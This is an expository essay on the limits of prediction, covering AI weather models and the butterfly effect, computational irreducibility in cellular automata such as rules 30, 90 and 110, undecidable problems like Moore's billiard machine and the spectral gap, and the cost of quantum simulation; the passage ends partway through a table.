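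Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, looked for the starting states from which GraphCast would forecast best. Because GraphCast is a neural network, a computer can efficiently calculate how a small change in any starting value would affect the forecast's error days later. They first ran a two-day forecast from the ERA5 state and compared it with the actual weather. They then adjusted the starting state slightly to reduce the error, and repeated this a hundred times. Next they lengthened the forecast three days at a time, adjusting the starting state again at each length, until the forecast covered two weeks.

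They did this for 732 starting times, two for each day of 2020. The adjustments were about as large as the errors that such weather records usually contain. The adjustments cut the mean squared error at ten days by 86% on average and by 77% in the worst case. For 61 of the starting times, Vonich and Hakim used more precise arithmetic and extended the adjustment to 32 days. Those forecasts remained useful for 27.5 days on average.

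Nobody could have issued these forecasts at the time, because finding each starting state required data on the following weeks' weather. In the fish pond example, someone who records each week for twenty weeks whether the pond is more or less than half full can work out the first week's density to about one part in a million. That is accurate enough to forecast all twenty weeks, but the estimate is available only after they have passed. Vonich and Hakim say they have shown only that such starting states exist, and they leave open whether anyone can find them in time.

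Vonich and Hakim also tried the adjusted starting states in a second AI model, Huawei's Pangu-Weather. After four days, the adjustments had cut GraphCast's error by 62% but Pangu-Weather's by only 21%. Pangu-Weather's average gain was largest at that point, and some of its forecasts got worse. Had the adjustments only corrected mistakes in the weather record, they should have helped both models about equally. Part of the gap has technical causes. For instance, Pangu-Weather starts from one moment instead of two, so it could use only half of each adjusted start. But Vonich and Hakim conclude that the adjustments also compensate for faults specific to GraphCast.

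The method may also exploit quirks of the network. People can make an image-recognition program mislabel a picture by changing it too slightly for anyone to notice, and the adjusted starting states might work similarly. Vonich and Hakim argue that their adjustments make physical sense. On average, the adjustments strengthen the circulation in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics, and other evidence suggests that ERA5 makes this circulation too weak. But adding the average adjustment alone to every starting state reduced the error by only 1–2%. Nearly all the benefit came from changes specific to each date, which nobody can check against a known fault in ERA5.

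Vonich and Hakim argue that if errors in small eddies limited forecasts to two weeks, no starting state should lead to a useful forecast of the real weather four weeks later. They suggest that small-scale errors may affect large weather systems only weakly.

### The missing butterfly effect

GraphCast isn't well suited to testing that idea, because AI weather models don't show the real butterfly effect. Palmer describes a 2023 experiment in which Tobias Selz and George Craig divided the usual starting errors by 1,000. The tiny errors grew very quickly at first in a physics-based model, as Lorenz's argument predicts, but not in the AI model Pangu-Weather.

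Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, traced the cause to coarse-grained training data, which leave out small and fast motions. They tested this on Lorenz 96, a set of equations that Lorenz devised as a miniature atmosphere. Its eight slow variables represent large weather systems, and its 256 fast ones represent small-scale motions. The researchers trained networks of identical design on records of this system that varied in detail.

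A network given only the slow variables, at fairly long intervals, forecast them well. It showed ordinary chaos without the butterfly effect, and small errors in the slow variables grew at about an eighth of the true rate. In a network given all the variables at every step of the calculation, tiny errors grew rapidly, much as they do in the true equations, but its forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times less accurate.

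Hassanzadeh and colleagues found the same trade-off in Pangu-Weather, which comes in four versions that move forward 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours at a time. As the step shrank from 24 hours to one, tiny errors grew faster and the useful range of the forecasts fell from 9.3 days to 2.0. This comparison is harder to interpret than the one with Lorenz 96, because the one-hour version has to run 24 times for each day of forecast, so its own errors have more chances to build up, and it sometimes behaves unphysically near the poles. Hassanzadeh and colleagues don't claim that its faster error growth is the real butterfly effect.

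They also trained networks to run the weather backwards. This should be practically impossible, because friction and mixing smooth out small differences over time, so reversing the equations makes the smallest errors grow rapidly. Yet one network gave useful estimates of past weather up to 6.5 days back, compared with 9.1 days for forward forecasts. They attribute this to AI models learning a smoother system than the real atmosphere. Such a model includes the average effect of small eddies on large weather systems without the fast-growing errors the eddies cause.

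This weakens Vonich and Hakim's conclusion, although Hassanzadeh and colleagues don't draw that inference themselves. A good starting state for GraphCast could exist even if small, unpredictable eddies limited forecasts of the real atmosphere to two weeks. GraphCast leaves these eddies out, but it is still chaotic, and errors in it double about once a day, so a tiny change to its starting state can greatly change its forecast later on. Given the real weather of the following month, a computer may be able to find a starting state that leads GraphCast along nearly the same path, including turns that the real atmosphere took because of eddies that formed later. A slightly different starting state can also make up for rounding errors.

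The limit may still be longer than two weeks. Much of the evidence for a two-week limit comes from physics-based models, and Hassanzadeh and colleagues caution that an AI model isn't necessarily wrong where it disagrees with those models. Vonich and Hakim propose running their starting states in a physics-based model, which would be a harder test because such a model does reproduce the butterfly effect. A method that found good starting states without using later weather would be even stronger evidence.

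### Weather beyond the record

AI models learn from only a few decades of weather, so they may have to forecast events more extreme than any in their training data. Physics-based models use the laws of motion, which, as *Beyond the record* (2026) points out, work the same way on a record-breaking day as on any other. Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues reported in 2026 that physics-based models did better on record-breaking extremes. *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate* (Beucler, Neelin and colleagues, 2026) lists such extremes among the weaknesses of AI forecasting.

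Newer tests suggest that much of the problem lay in the kind of forecast being compared. Many AI models learn to minimize the squared error of a single forecast, which they do by predicting the average of the likely outcomes. If tomorrow's high is equally likely to be 36 or 44 degrees, such a model will predict 40. If the existing record is 42 and the high reaches 44, the model will seem to have missed the new record, even if it had correctly learned that there was a 50% chance of one.

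*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested AI models that give a range of possible outcomes. These models forecast extreme heat better than ECMWF's physics-based system in every region and at every forecast length examined, and they missed fewer records. *Beyond the record* reports the same for most of the weather variables it covers. Even among models that give a single forecast, *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) found that GraphCast and another AI model, FuXi, were usually the most informative about extremes, once the comparison allowed for what each model was designed to predict.

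AI forecasting still relies on physics-based models. Beucler and colleagues note that these models help produce the weather records that AI systems learn from, and usually the starting states for their forecasts.

### Many forecasts instead of one

Forecasters run a model many times from slightly different starting states, as Laskar and Gastineau did for the planets. The resulting set of forecasts, typically about 50, shows a range of outcomes and is called an ensemble. If 15 of the 50 runs bring rain to a town on Saturday, the forecast is a 30% chance of rain. Some AI systems instead feed random numbers into a neural network to generate many possible futures from the same starting state, which takes much less computation.

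The two-week limit is an average, and an ensemble also shows how far ahead a forecast is useful on a particular day. Forecasters can trust the details for longer when the runs stay close together, but a single forecast would be misleading if they soon separate. Averaging the runs also removes some of the errors that differ between them. Vonich and Hakim cite earlier work in which ensembles kept some skill for about 23 days.

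The probabilities are useful only if they are right, meaning that events given a 30% chance happen about three times in ten. Runs that separate too slowly make a forecast look more certain than it is, and the missing butterfly effect could cause this. But Hassanzadeh and colleagues found that AI and physics-based runs separate at similar rates when starting errors are as large as today's. The rates differ when the starting errors are much smaller.

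A reliable probability is enough for many decisions. Relief agencies used to wait for a disaster before they sent food, medicine and shelter, because single forecasts were too unreliable to act on. According to Palmer, they now choose a probability in advance and send supplies when the forecast exceeds it. Suppose sending supplies early costs $1 million, and failing to do so before a flood costs $10 million. Sending them early then pays whenever the chance of a flood is above 10%, even though about nine shipments in ten will be unnecessary when the chance is close to 10%.

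## Computational irreducibility: when there is no shortcut

Even with an exact starting state and the right law, a forecaster has to do the calculation. Astronomers can predict eclipses with formulas, but nobody has found a formula that would replace the steps of a weather simulation, and perhaps there isn't one.

In 1984 and 1985, the physicist Stephen Wolfram claimed that the only way to find out what many systems will do, including some very simple ones, is to run them. A process is *computationally irreducible* if no method can work out its outcome in substantially fewer steps than the process itself takes. The term is unrelated to "irreducible complexity", an argument against evolution.

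### A row of black and white cells

Wolfram based his claim on *cellular automata*, which are rows or grids of cells that all change together, one step at a time, according to the same rule. The simplest kind is a single row of black or white cells, where each cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible colourings, and a rule gives the new colour for each, so there are 2⁸, or 256, such rules. Wolfram numbered each rule by reading its eight new colours as a binary number.

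Rule 30 is easy to run by hand. A cell's next colour is black if exactly one of two conditions is true: its left neighbour is black, or at least one of the cell itself and its right neighbour is black.

Start with one black cell in a white row. The cell to its left has a black right neighbour and a white left one, so it turns black. The black cell has a white left neighbour and is itself black, so it stays black. The cell to its right has a black left neighbour, and the other two cells are white, so it turns black as well. In the next step the middle cell of the three turns white, because its left neighbour is black and so is the cell itself. With 1 for black and 0 for white, the first five rows are:

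```
    1
   111
  11001
 1101111
110010001
```

The pattern widens by two cells each step, and much of it looks random. Computing every row in turn up to row n takes about n² cell updates, so a million rows take about a trillion.

Some other rules soon produce a blank or unchanging row, some produce repeating or nested patterns, and a few produce small structures that travel along the row and collide. Israeli and Goldenfeld (2004), in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, describe how Wolfram conjectured from computer experiments that most of the random-looking rules, and most of those with travelling structures, are irreducible. He also suggested that irreducible systems are common in nature, and that this is why physicists find complex systems so hard to understand.

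### Rule 90, where one can jump ahead

A rule can produce random-looking output without being irreducible. Under rule 90, a cell turns black if exactly one of its two neighbours is black. From a random starting row, the output looks about as disorderly as rule 30's, but rule 90 has a shortcut.

If black counts as 1, white counts as 0, and 1 + 1 equals 0, then each cell's new value under rule 90 is the sum of its two neighbours' values. After two steps, a cell's value is the sum of the starting values of the cells two places to its left and right, plus its own starting value twice. The two copies of its own value cancel, so two steps amount to adding the cells two places away on either side. By the same argument, four steps amount to adding the cells four places away, and 1,024 steps to adding the cells 1,024 places away.

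One can advance 1,000 steps in six jumps of 512, 256, 128, 64, 32 and 8 steps. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) applies the same shortcut to rule 102, a closely related rule in which each cell adds its own value to its right neighbour's. Computing one cell's value after T steps takes T(T + 1)/2 updates if done step by step. For 1,024 steps, that is 524,800 updates, while the shortcut takes one addition.

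The trick works because the effects of the starting cells simply add together. In rule 30 they don't, because of the condition "at least one of the other two". If a cell is black, the colour of its right neighbour makes no difference to what it becomes, so nobody can calculate the effect of one cell without knowing the others.

### What is known about rule 30

Nobody has found a shortcut for rule 30 or proved that none exists. In *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, Wolfram (2019) offered prizes for settling three questions about the column of cells directly below the first black one: whether it ever starts repeating, whether black and white are equally common in it in the long run, and whether finding its nth cell takes at least about n steps of work. Computers have run the rule for a billion steps without the column repeating, but it could still start later. All three questions were still open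 in October 2026, according to Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler's *Rule 30*, a web page that follows work on the problem.

The conjecture in the last question would still hold if someone found a method that takes only n steps, far fewer than the roughly n² updates that step-by-step simulation takes.

Recent results show that a proof is still far off. *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30* (2026) proves that the centre column can't stay one colour for ever if the starting row has a finite, nonzero number of black cells. Under rule 90, the centre column stays white for ever if the only black cells at the start are the two on either side of the centre, because the left and right halves of the row remain mirror images. But the rule 30 result doesn't show that the centre column is hard to predict, because a column that changes colour can still be very easy to predict.

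*Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (2026) rules out some simple shortcuts for rule 30. For rule 90, a small machine can read the binary digits of n and report the colour of a given column at step n without simulating the earlier steps. Using the first 131,072 cells of rule 30's centre column, the paper shows that any such machine for that column would need at least 8,191 internal states if it read the digits from last to first. A larger machine or a different sort of program might still work.

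The odds that a cell is black are much easier to find than its actual colour. *Symmetric Nonlinear Cellular Automata as Algebraic References for Rule 30* (2026) shows that if the starting row is random, every cell at every later step has exactly a 50% chance of being black. Because of the left neighbour's role in the rule, changing the colour of the starting cell t places to the left always changes the colour of the chosen cell after t steps, so exactly half of all starting rows make it black. This doesn't answer the prize question about equal numbers of black and white, because that question concerns a single starting row.

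### Rule 110 and parallel computers

Under rule 110, a white cell takes the colour of its right neighbour, and a black cell stays black unless both its neighbours are black. Matthew Cook proved in a 2004 paper that this rule can run any computer program. The starting row encodes the program and its data, moving patterns of cells carry the information, and collisions between these patterns process it.

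This puts a firm limit on shortcuts. Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, explain that no method can greatly speed up every program, because some programs already solve their problems in close to the fewest steps possible. Cook's construction for running programs on rule 110 slowed them down enormously. In 2006 Turlough Neary and Damien Woods found a much faster one, in which the number of steps grows only as a fixed power of the number the program would normally take. Rule 110 therefore has no shortcut as powerful as rule 90's. Starting from one black cell, the work of finding a cell of rule 90 at step t grows only with the number of digits in t, and no method can do as well for rule 110 from every starting row with a short description.

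Neary and Woods also proved that predicting rule 110 is *P-complete*. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Predicting n steps of rule 110 takes about n² updates, so it is in P. It is P-complete because every other problem in P can be translated into a question about rule 110 with little computation.

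This matters for computers that do many calculations at once. With one processor for each cell, a computer can update a whole row in one round, so n steps take n rounds. For rule 90, jumping cuts 1,000 steps to six rounds. If someone could make similar cuts for rule 110 with a reasonable number of processors, the same method would work for every problem in P. Most computer scientists think some problems in P have to be solved largely in sequence, but nobody has proved it.

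*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) states without that condition that finding a cell of rule 110 requires simulating every step in sequence. That claim is stronger than what has been proved. Even if the common belief is right, P-completeness allows smaller savings, such as computing a million steps in a thousand parallel rounds. P-completeness also concerns the hardest starting rows, and many others may be easy.

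Some modest savings are possible. Israeli and Goldenfeld's longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (2006), points out that rule 110 never produces certain patterns, so a program that updates cells in large blocks can leave those patterns out of its tables. For blocks of 21 cells, this shrinks the table to about 3% of its full size. The saving is a constant factor, and the number of steps still grows as before.

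### Defining irreducibility

"No shortcut" is hard to define. Zwirn and Delahaye consider several definitions and reject them. Under one, an automaton is irreducible if its rows get harder and harder to describe. But a rule that adds one black cell to each end of a black stripe at every step would meet this definition, even though it is easy to say what row n looks like. Its rows take more and more digits to describe only because n itself gets longer.

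Computational irreducibility is different from being hard to describe. A billion rows of rule 30 can be described very briefly by giving the rule, the starting cell and the number of rows, but getting from that description to the last row seems to take a lot of computation. Sornette and Osorio (2010), in *Prediction*, write that most systems have been proved irreducible, but the theorem they cite is that most series of data have no description shorter than the series itself.

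Another candidate definition requires only that no program find row n faster than a simulation does. Zwirn and Delahaye think this misses half of the idea, since a program might take just as long but get there by a completely different route. They therefore add a condition about the route. In the version that Zwirn (2013), in *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy*, gives for any function f of a whole number n, it goes roughly as follows:

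- A program *simulates* f if, on its way to f(n), it produces f(1), f(2) and so on in order.
- A program *approximates* a simulation if it instead produces a series of intermediate results, from each of which a second program can get the matching value of f in no more than about the time of one average step.
- The function is *strongly irreducible* if every program that computes it, for every n, works by way of such an approximation.

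Zwirn proves that no program can then beat the best simulation by more than a constant factor. He also allows a weaker kind of irreducibility, in which the condition holds for infinitely many values of n but not all. Without this weaker kind, inserting a 1 after each value of an irreducible function would produce a function that no longer counted as irreducible.

The definition has several difficulties. It requires a single program that works for every n, because for any one n the fastest program is one that prints the answer. It assumes that a fastest program exists, although mathematicians have constructed problems for which there is always a much faster program. Speed also depends on the machine. To check whether a string of n symbols reads the same backwards, a simple computer with one memory tape needs about n² steps, and one with two tapes needs about n. The description of the problem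 may matter too. Zwirn cites a study of a game with an easy shortcut that seemed to disappear when the researchers rewrote the rules in an equivalent form.

The largest difficulty is that nobody has proved that any natural example meets the definition. Zwirn and Delahaye leave open whether rules 30 and 110 do. Zwirn offers two functions that seem to be strongly irreducible, but says that a rigorous proof remains to be found. One of them counts how many starting patterns in the Game of Life, a two-dimensional automaton, are still alive after n steps.

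A more recent paper, *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency* (2025), defines a system as irreducible if no algorithm can predict it with much less work than simulation from almost any starting state. The paper then presents as a theorem that irreducible systems have no general shortcut, but this follows directly from the definition and doesn't help identify which systems are irreducible.

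### Chaotic but easy to compute

Irreducibility and chaos can occur separately. The fish pond's rule, which mathematicians call the logistic map at r = 4, is chaotic but has an exact formula for the density after n weeks:

xₙ = sin²(2ⁿ arcsin √x₀).

The formula saves a lot of work. Multiplying a number by 2ⁿ moves its binary digits n places to the left. Because sin² repeats every half-turn, the digits that now represent whole half-turns can be dropped, and the rest determine the density. Finding the density in week 1,000 therefore takes more than 1,000 binary digits of the starting angle, or about 300 decimal digits. A step-by-step calculation needs about as many digits, plus a long multiplication for every week. Nobody can measure the fish density in a real pond to 300 digits, so the shortcut doesn't help forecast it.

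By contrast, the only obstacle to predicting rule 30 is the amount of computation. Its starting state is one black cell, which requires no measurement, and the calculation involves no rounding, so anyone who runs it correctly gets the right answer, however far ahead they go.

### From "no shortcut" to "build it and see"

It can seem obvious that if people can find out what a system does only by running it, they have to build it and watch. The argument needs three premises:

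1. The system is irreducible, so finding its exact state after n steps takes about n steps of work.
2. The people asking need to know that exact state.
3. Only the system itself, or a physical copy of it, can carry out the steps.

If all three are true, a physical trial is the only way to get the answer.

The first premise is a conjecture for almost every system an engineer might care about. Wolfram's wider claim rests on two ideas, that natural processes are computations like those of cellular automata and that nearly all the ones that don't settle down or repeat can run any program. In *Setting the Demons Loose*, Tabatabaei Ghomi (2022) grants both for the sake of argument but notes that each is open to objection.

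The third premise is false in general, because a computer can carry out the steps too. Mark Bedau, a philosopher who has used irreducibility to explain why some large-scale behaviour seems to come from nowhere, accepts this. According to Tabatabaei Ghomi, Bedau holds that someone can follow the steps in the system itself, in a physical replica or in a computer simulation. Irreducibility means that they can't skip the steps, whichever of these they use.

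Computational irreducibility also concerns the number of steps, not the time they take, and a computer may carry out each step much faster than nature does. Laskar and Gastineau's simulations ran about fifteen billion times as fast as the planets move, so they would have given an answer long before the event even if the solar system is irreducible. A physical trial with a full-size copy of the solar system would have been useless because the copy would move no faster than the original.

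Sometimes a physical system runs faster than its simulation, as the falling sheet of paper does. This happens because each step of the simulation takes so much computation, and it would be true whether or not the sheet's motion had an undiscovered shortcut. Rule 30 may well be irreducible, but nobody needs to build a physical version of it because each step takes so little computation.

Doubt about the model is still a good reason to run a physical trial, whether or not the system has a simple formula.

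The third premise comes closest to being true for systems with a vast number of parts. Sornette and Osorio put the number of air molecules in an office at about 10²⁵. No computer can follow them all, although the air in the office goes through every step. But the gas law pV = nRT gives the air pressure from only the volume, the temperature and the amount of air. Calculating the pressure doesn't require the exact state, so the second premise fails.

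### Merging cells

Israeli and Goldenfeld made this the basis of their reply to Wolfram. They argue that even if complex systems are irreducible, physicists may not have to give up solvable equations and rely on simulation, because forecasts don't have to be infinitely precise. Physicists usually want averages or large-scale features. Their models are also correct only down to a certain scale, so physicists have little interest in predictions below it.

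Replacing a detailed description by one that keeps only such features is called *coarse-graining*. To find out how often it makes a complex system simpler, they tried it on all 256 rules:

1. Divide the row into blocks of N cells, and treat each block as one large cell.
2. Choose a colour for each of the 2ᴺ patterns a block can have. Different patterns can get the same colour, so this step loses information.
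3. Look for a new rule that works on the large cells alone. Running the old rule for N steps and then colouring the blocks must give the same row as colouring the blocks first and running the new rule once.

The match has to be exact for every possible starting row. If it fails, they try other colours or a different block size.

Rule 146, for example, produces a complicated, random-looking pattern. A cell turns black if it and both its neighbours are black, or if it is white and exactly one neighbour is black. We can merge the cells in threes and colour a large cell black only if all three of its cells are black.

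To predict whether a block will be all black three steps from now, we can use the fact that under rule 146, three black cells in a row can come only from five black cells in a row. The rule makes a cell black only if the cell and its two neighbours were all black, or if just one of the neighbours was black and the other two cells were white. Suppose the left-hand cell of the three came from black, white, white. The middle cell could then be black only if the fourth of the five earlier cells was black. But the right-hand cell would then come from a black cell with a white left neighbour, which rule 146 turns white. If the left-hand cell came from white, white, black instead, the middle cell would turn white for the same reason. The left-hand cell must therefore have come from three black cells, and the other two can be black only if the fourth and fifth cells were black too.

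By the same reasoning, five black cells must come from seven, and seven from nine. So a block is all black after three steps exactly when it and the blocks on either side were all black at the start. A large cell is therefore black at the next step only if it and both its neighbours are black now, which is rule 128.

Rule 128 is easy to predict because a black stretch loses one large cell at each end at every step. We can therefore tell, without running either rule, that a stretch of 12 large cells, or 36 small ones, disappears after six steps of rule 128, or 18 steps of rule 146. Merging pairs in the same way wouldn't work, because two black cells can come from black, white, white, black as well as from four black cells.

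The merged row leaves out most of what makes rule 146 complicated. Small changes in the starting row can spread through the fine pattern without limit, but the merged row stays the same as long as they don't create or destroy an all-black block. However, the merged row also provides little information for forecasting. If the starting row is random, only one block in 512 will be all black after three steps, so the forecast for most of the row is "not all black".

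Other ways of merging keep more useful information. Rule 184 is a simple model of traffic on a one-lane road, in which a black cell is a car that moves right whenever the next cell is empty. Israeli and Goldenfeld merged its cells in pairs and coloured each pair by the number of cars in it. The resulting three-colour automaton shows empty road, flowing traffic and jams, but not the positions of individual cars.

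### How far the reply goes

Israeli and Goldenfeld found a coarse-graining for 240 of the 256 rules, including some random-looking ones and some with travelling structures. The other 16 were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, and the versions of these with left and right swapped, black and white swapped, or both. They didn't know whether those rules can't be coarse-grained or whether their computers were too slow to find a way, though they suspected the latter.

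The search is difficult because the number of possibilities grows quickly with block size. For blocks of seven cells, there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ ways to assign one of two colours to each pattern. Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, wrote a program that abandons a choice as soon as it leads to a contradiction, which let them search blocks of up to seven cells on a laptop. They looked only for ways to turn one of the 256 rules into another. They found 56 new ones, but none for the 16 rules with no known coarse-graining, and they leave open whether any exist.

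The figure of 240 overstates the achievement, because many of those rules were already easy to predict and some of the coarse-grainings give almost no information. Rule 110 is the only one of the 256 that Israeli and Goldenfeld count as proven to be irreducible, by which they mean that it can run any program, so there are questions about it that no algorithm can always answer. They found that it reduces to rule 0, under which every cell turns white at once, because rule 110 never produces the pattern white, black, white, black, white. If a block of five cells is coloured black when it has that pattern and white otherwise, every block stays white after the first step. The forecast is correct but shows only that one pattern will never appear again, and Israeli and Goldenfeld themselves call the result trivial.

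Israeli and Goldenfeld offer two better cases. One is a 14-colour automaton, designed by Jürgen Albert and Karel Culik, that can also run any program. Its designers left part of the rule unspecified. By completing the rule suitably, Israeli and Goldenfeld could merge its cells in pairs to get a four-colour automaton that never changes. The merged version correctly shows three kinds of lasting structure and leaves out everything else. They made up the other case, in which each cell carries a letter that follows rule 110 and a digit that follows rule 128. The digits are easy to predict without tracking the letters. Both examples show that an irreducible system can have large-scale features that are easy to predict and not completely trivial. They don't show that most such systems do, or that the predictable features will be the ones people want to know about.

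Tabatabaei Ghomi argues more generally that irreducibility makes prediction impossible only if we demand an answer in every case, for unlimited times or with unlimited precision. If irreducibility means that no single algorithm can answer every question about a system, several algorithms may still each answer many of them. If it means that no algorithm is faster in the long run, one may still be faster over the times we need to predict. In one of Tabatabaei Ghomi's examples, two programs count dividing bacteria. The work one of them does roughly doubles with each generation, so it eventually becomes hopelessly slow, but it is faster than the other for the first ten generations. If irreducibility rules out only perfectly precise forecasts, less precise ones are still possible, and no science has ever achieved perfect precision.

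One of his examples is less convincing. He writes that irreducibility doesn't rule out a pinball genius predicting the ball's position with strikingly high accuracy. That is true, but chaos prevents such accuracy after about a dozen bounces.

The argument also doesn't show that any particular system is predictable. Somebody still has to find a description that leaves out the unmanageable details and keeps the features of interest, and so far nobody has found one for rule 30. Such a description can come from theory, as rule 128 did, or from experiment. Robert Boyle published part of the gas law in 1662, after squeezing air in a glass tube and measuring its volume. Daniel Bernoulli didn't derive it from the motion of tiny particles until 1738. People can now apply the law to the air in a new room without repeating Boyle's experiment.

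## Problems no algorithm solves, and problems too costly to solve

An irreducible process has no shortcut, but anyone with enough computing time can still work out its state at any step. Some questions about physical systems are harder. A class of yes-or-no questions is *undecidable* if no single algorithm answers all of them correctly. A problem is *intractable* if an algorithm can solve it, but the time or memory required grows too fast with the size of the problem to be practical.

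Finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities by checking every route is intractable. Twenty cities allow about 6 × 10¹⁶ routes, and a computer that checks a billion a second would need about two years. Thirty cities would take it ten thousand times the age of the universe. A faster computer or a cleverer method helps with a problem like this, but neither can make an undecidable problem decidable.

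People arguing online about what an AI could calculate often use "incomputable" both for problems no algorithm can solve and for problems that take too much computation, and sometimes for chaos as well. In the replies to *Contra EY*, one reader gives the chaotic motion of several bodies under gravity as an example of a problem not known to be computable. Another answers that the difficulty is sensitivity to the starting state, which small corrections along the way can deal with.

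### The halting problem

The best-known undecidable problem is the *halting problem*, the question of whether a program will ever stop. Turing proved it undecidable by supposing that someone had a program, H, that always gave the right answer. They could then write another program, D, that takes the text of any program and uses H to find out whether that program would stop if given its own text. If H's answer is yes, D runs for ever, and if it is no, D stops.

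When D is given its own text as input, it runs forever if H predicts that it will stop, and stops if H predicts that it will run forever. H is wrong either way, so no such program can exist.

### A ball among mirrors

In *Unpredictability and Undecidability in Dynamical Systems*, Moore (1990) extended this result to a mechanical system with one moving part, a particle that moves without friction among a finite number of fixed, curved mirrors. Moore showed how to arrange the mirrors so that the particle's motion carries out any chosen program.

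The program is in the form of a Turing machine, which works on an endless tape of 0s and 1s. At each step it reads one symbol, may replace it, and moves one place left or right. The ball does the same:

1. The ball repeatedly passes up through a flat surface. Two numbers give the point where it crosses, and their binary digits hold the two halves of the tape.
2. The leading digits determine which part of the surface the ball crosses, and each part has its own set of mirrors. The ball's path therefore depends on the symbol at the current place on the tape.
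3. The mirrors move the ball to a different part of the surface, which changes the leading digits and so writes a new symbol.
4. Curved mirrors stretch one coordinate and shrink the other. This moves all the digits along by one place, just as doubling θ did for the fish.
5. The ball returns to the surface for the next step.

One region of the surface stands for "stopped", and the ball reaches it only if the program stops. Turing's theorem implies that no algorithm can determine for every starting point whether the ball will reach that region, even when the starting point is known exactly. Dyhr and colleagues use the same idea in their fluid flows that can compute.

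This difficulty is different from chaos. Someone who knew the fish pond's starting density exactly could forecast any week by looking further along the digits of θ, but exact knowledge isn't enough for the ball. The ball's motion need not be chaotic, because the digits move back and forth instead of always in one direction, and in Moore's examples small errors typically grow more slowly than exponentially.

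Moore's ball moves in three dimensions, and he suspected that simpler systems might not be able to compute in this way. Miranda and Ramos (2025), in *Two-Dimensional Billiards Are Turing Complete*, proved that a ball on a flat table can. If the program it simulates stops, the ball hits a wall at a right angle, retraces its path, and repeats that path forever. If the program never stops, the path never repeats. Therefore, no algorithm can always tell whether a ball's path will repeat. It is hard to imagine building such a table, though, because some of its walls have infinitely many ripples, each finer than the last.

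### A material that changes with size

Undecidability also affects the *spectral gap* of a material, which is the energy needed to lift it out of its lowest-energy state. The gap largely determines how the material behaves near absolute zero. Some materials have no gap, so any amount of energy, however small, is enough. *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap* (Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and Wolf, 2015) describes a family of imaginary materials, each a flat grid of quantum particles whose lowest-energy state encodes the running of a program. The material has a gap if the program stops and no gap if it runs forever. No algorithm can therefore work out, for every material, whether the forces between neighbouring particles produce a gap.

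The proof is about infinite grids. Physicists usually study them by simulating larger and larger pieces and extrapolating. Cubitt and colleagues point out that this can fail with their materials. A piece may seem to have no gap at every size anyone tries, then develop a large gap as soon as it passes a certain size. No algorithm can calculate that size in general. Measuring real samples would fail too, since the next size up might behave differently.

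### What undecidability leaves open

These results would matter less to an engineer than they might seem to, partly because they concern unlimited time. A computer can decide whether Moore's ball will reach the region within a million steps by simulating those steps.

These results rule out a method that works for every case, but some particular cases can still be solved. Moore's example of a hard case was a program that searches for a counterexample to Fermat's last theorem and stops if it finds one. When he wrote, nobody knew whether it would stop. Andrew Wiles's proof, published in 1995, showed that it never will. Similarly, as Quanta Magazine's *‘Next-Level’ Chaos Traces the True Limit of Predictability* (2025) explains, theorists may still be able to calculate the gap of copper. Cubitt and colleagues also proved that, for some individual materials, the existence of a gap can be neither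 proved nor disproved from the accepted axioms of mathematics. But their method can't identify any of these materials, and they describe the models in their proof as highly artificial.

Finally, the results assume perfect precision. Moore's ball needs a position with infinitely many exact digits, and any real ball is subject to small random disturbances. *Noise vs computational intractability in dynamics* (Braverman, Grigo and Rojas, 2012) studies how such disturbances affect systems whose states stay within a bounded range. Even the long-run statistics of some of these systems are impossible to compute, but adding a small random disturbance at every step makes them computable for almost every size of disturbance. The noise makes the next few steps harder to predict, but it also blurs the fine digits that encode the system's tape. *Space-bounded Church-Turing thesis and computational tractability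 of closed systems* (2019) extends the result to systems that take infinitely many numbers to describe.

A tiny change to the forces can have a similar effect. Later work extended the spectral-gap result from grids to single rows of particles. Castilla-Castellano and Lucia (2026), in *Instability of the undecidable behavior of the spectral gap in 1D*, showed that an arbitrarily small extra energy, added in the right place, makes the question decidable for that family of rows. The undecidability proof for rows depends on two energies cancelling exactly, and the extra energy upsets that balance. It is then enough to check rows up to a length that can be calculated in advance. Nobody knows whether a similarly small change would make the question decidable for flat grids.

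Physicists disagree about how much undecidability matters in practice. Quanta Magazine reports the view that it matters little to people, because every object in a laboratory has a finite number of parts, and someone could in principle list all their possible arrangements. Moore disagrees, and other physicists point out that scientists need infinite idealisations, such as models that treat the ocean as a continuous fluid.

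### Watching the ball

Building Moore's machine and watching it could show that the ball reaches the region, but no amount of watching could confirm that it never will. If the ball hasn't arrived after a year, it might still arrive the next day. A simulation has the same limitation. A real ball would also drift off the ideal path within a few bounces, so the trial wouldn't even answer the original question.

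If no algorithm can solve a problem, a trial could solve it only if some physical process can compute things that no computer can. Braverman and colleagues cite the Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a Turing machine can do any calculation that a physical device can finish. If the thesis is right, undecidability is never a reason to prefer a trial to a simulation of the same system.

### The cost of quantum simulation

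A much better reason for a trial is that a simulation can require too much computation, especially when quantum effects matter. An electron's spin, for example, is either up or down when someone measures it. Before the measurement, quantum mechanics describes the spin with two numbers, which give the odds of each result. Two electrons have four possible results (up-up, up-down, down-up and down-down), three have eight, and n have 2ⁿ.

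If the particles had never interacted, we could describe each one separately and would need only 2n numbers. But interactions link them, so that the odds for one depend on the results for the others. In general, an exact description then needs a separate number for every combination:

| Particles | Numbers needed | Memory, at 16 bytes per number |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 16 kilobytes |
| 50 | about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | about 18 million gigabytes |
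| 300 | about 2 × 10⁹⁰ | more than anyone could build |

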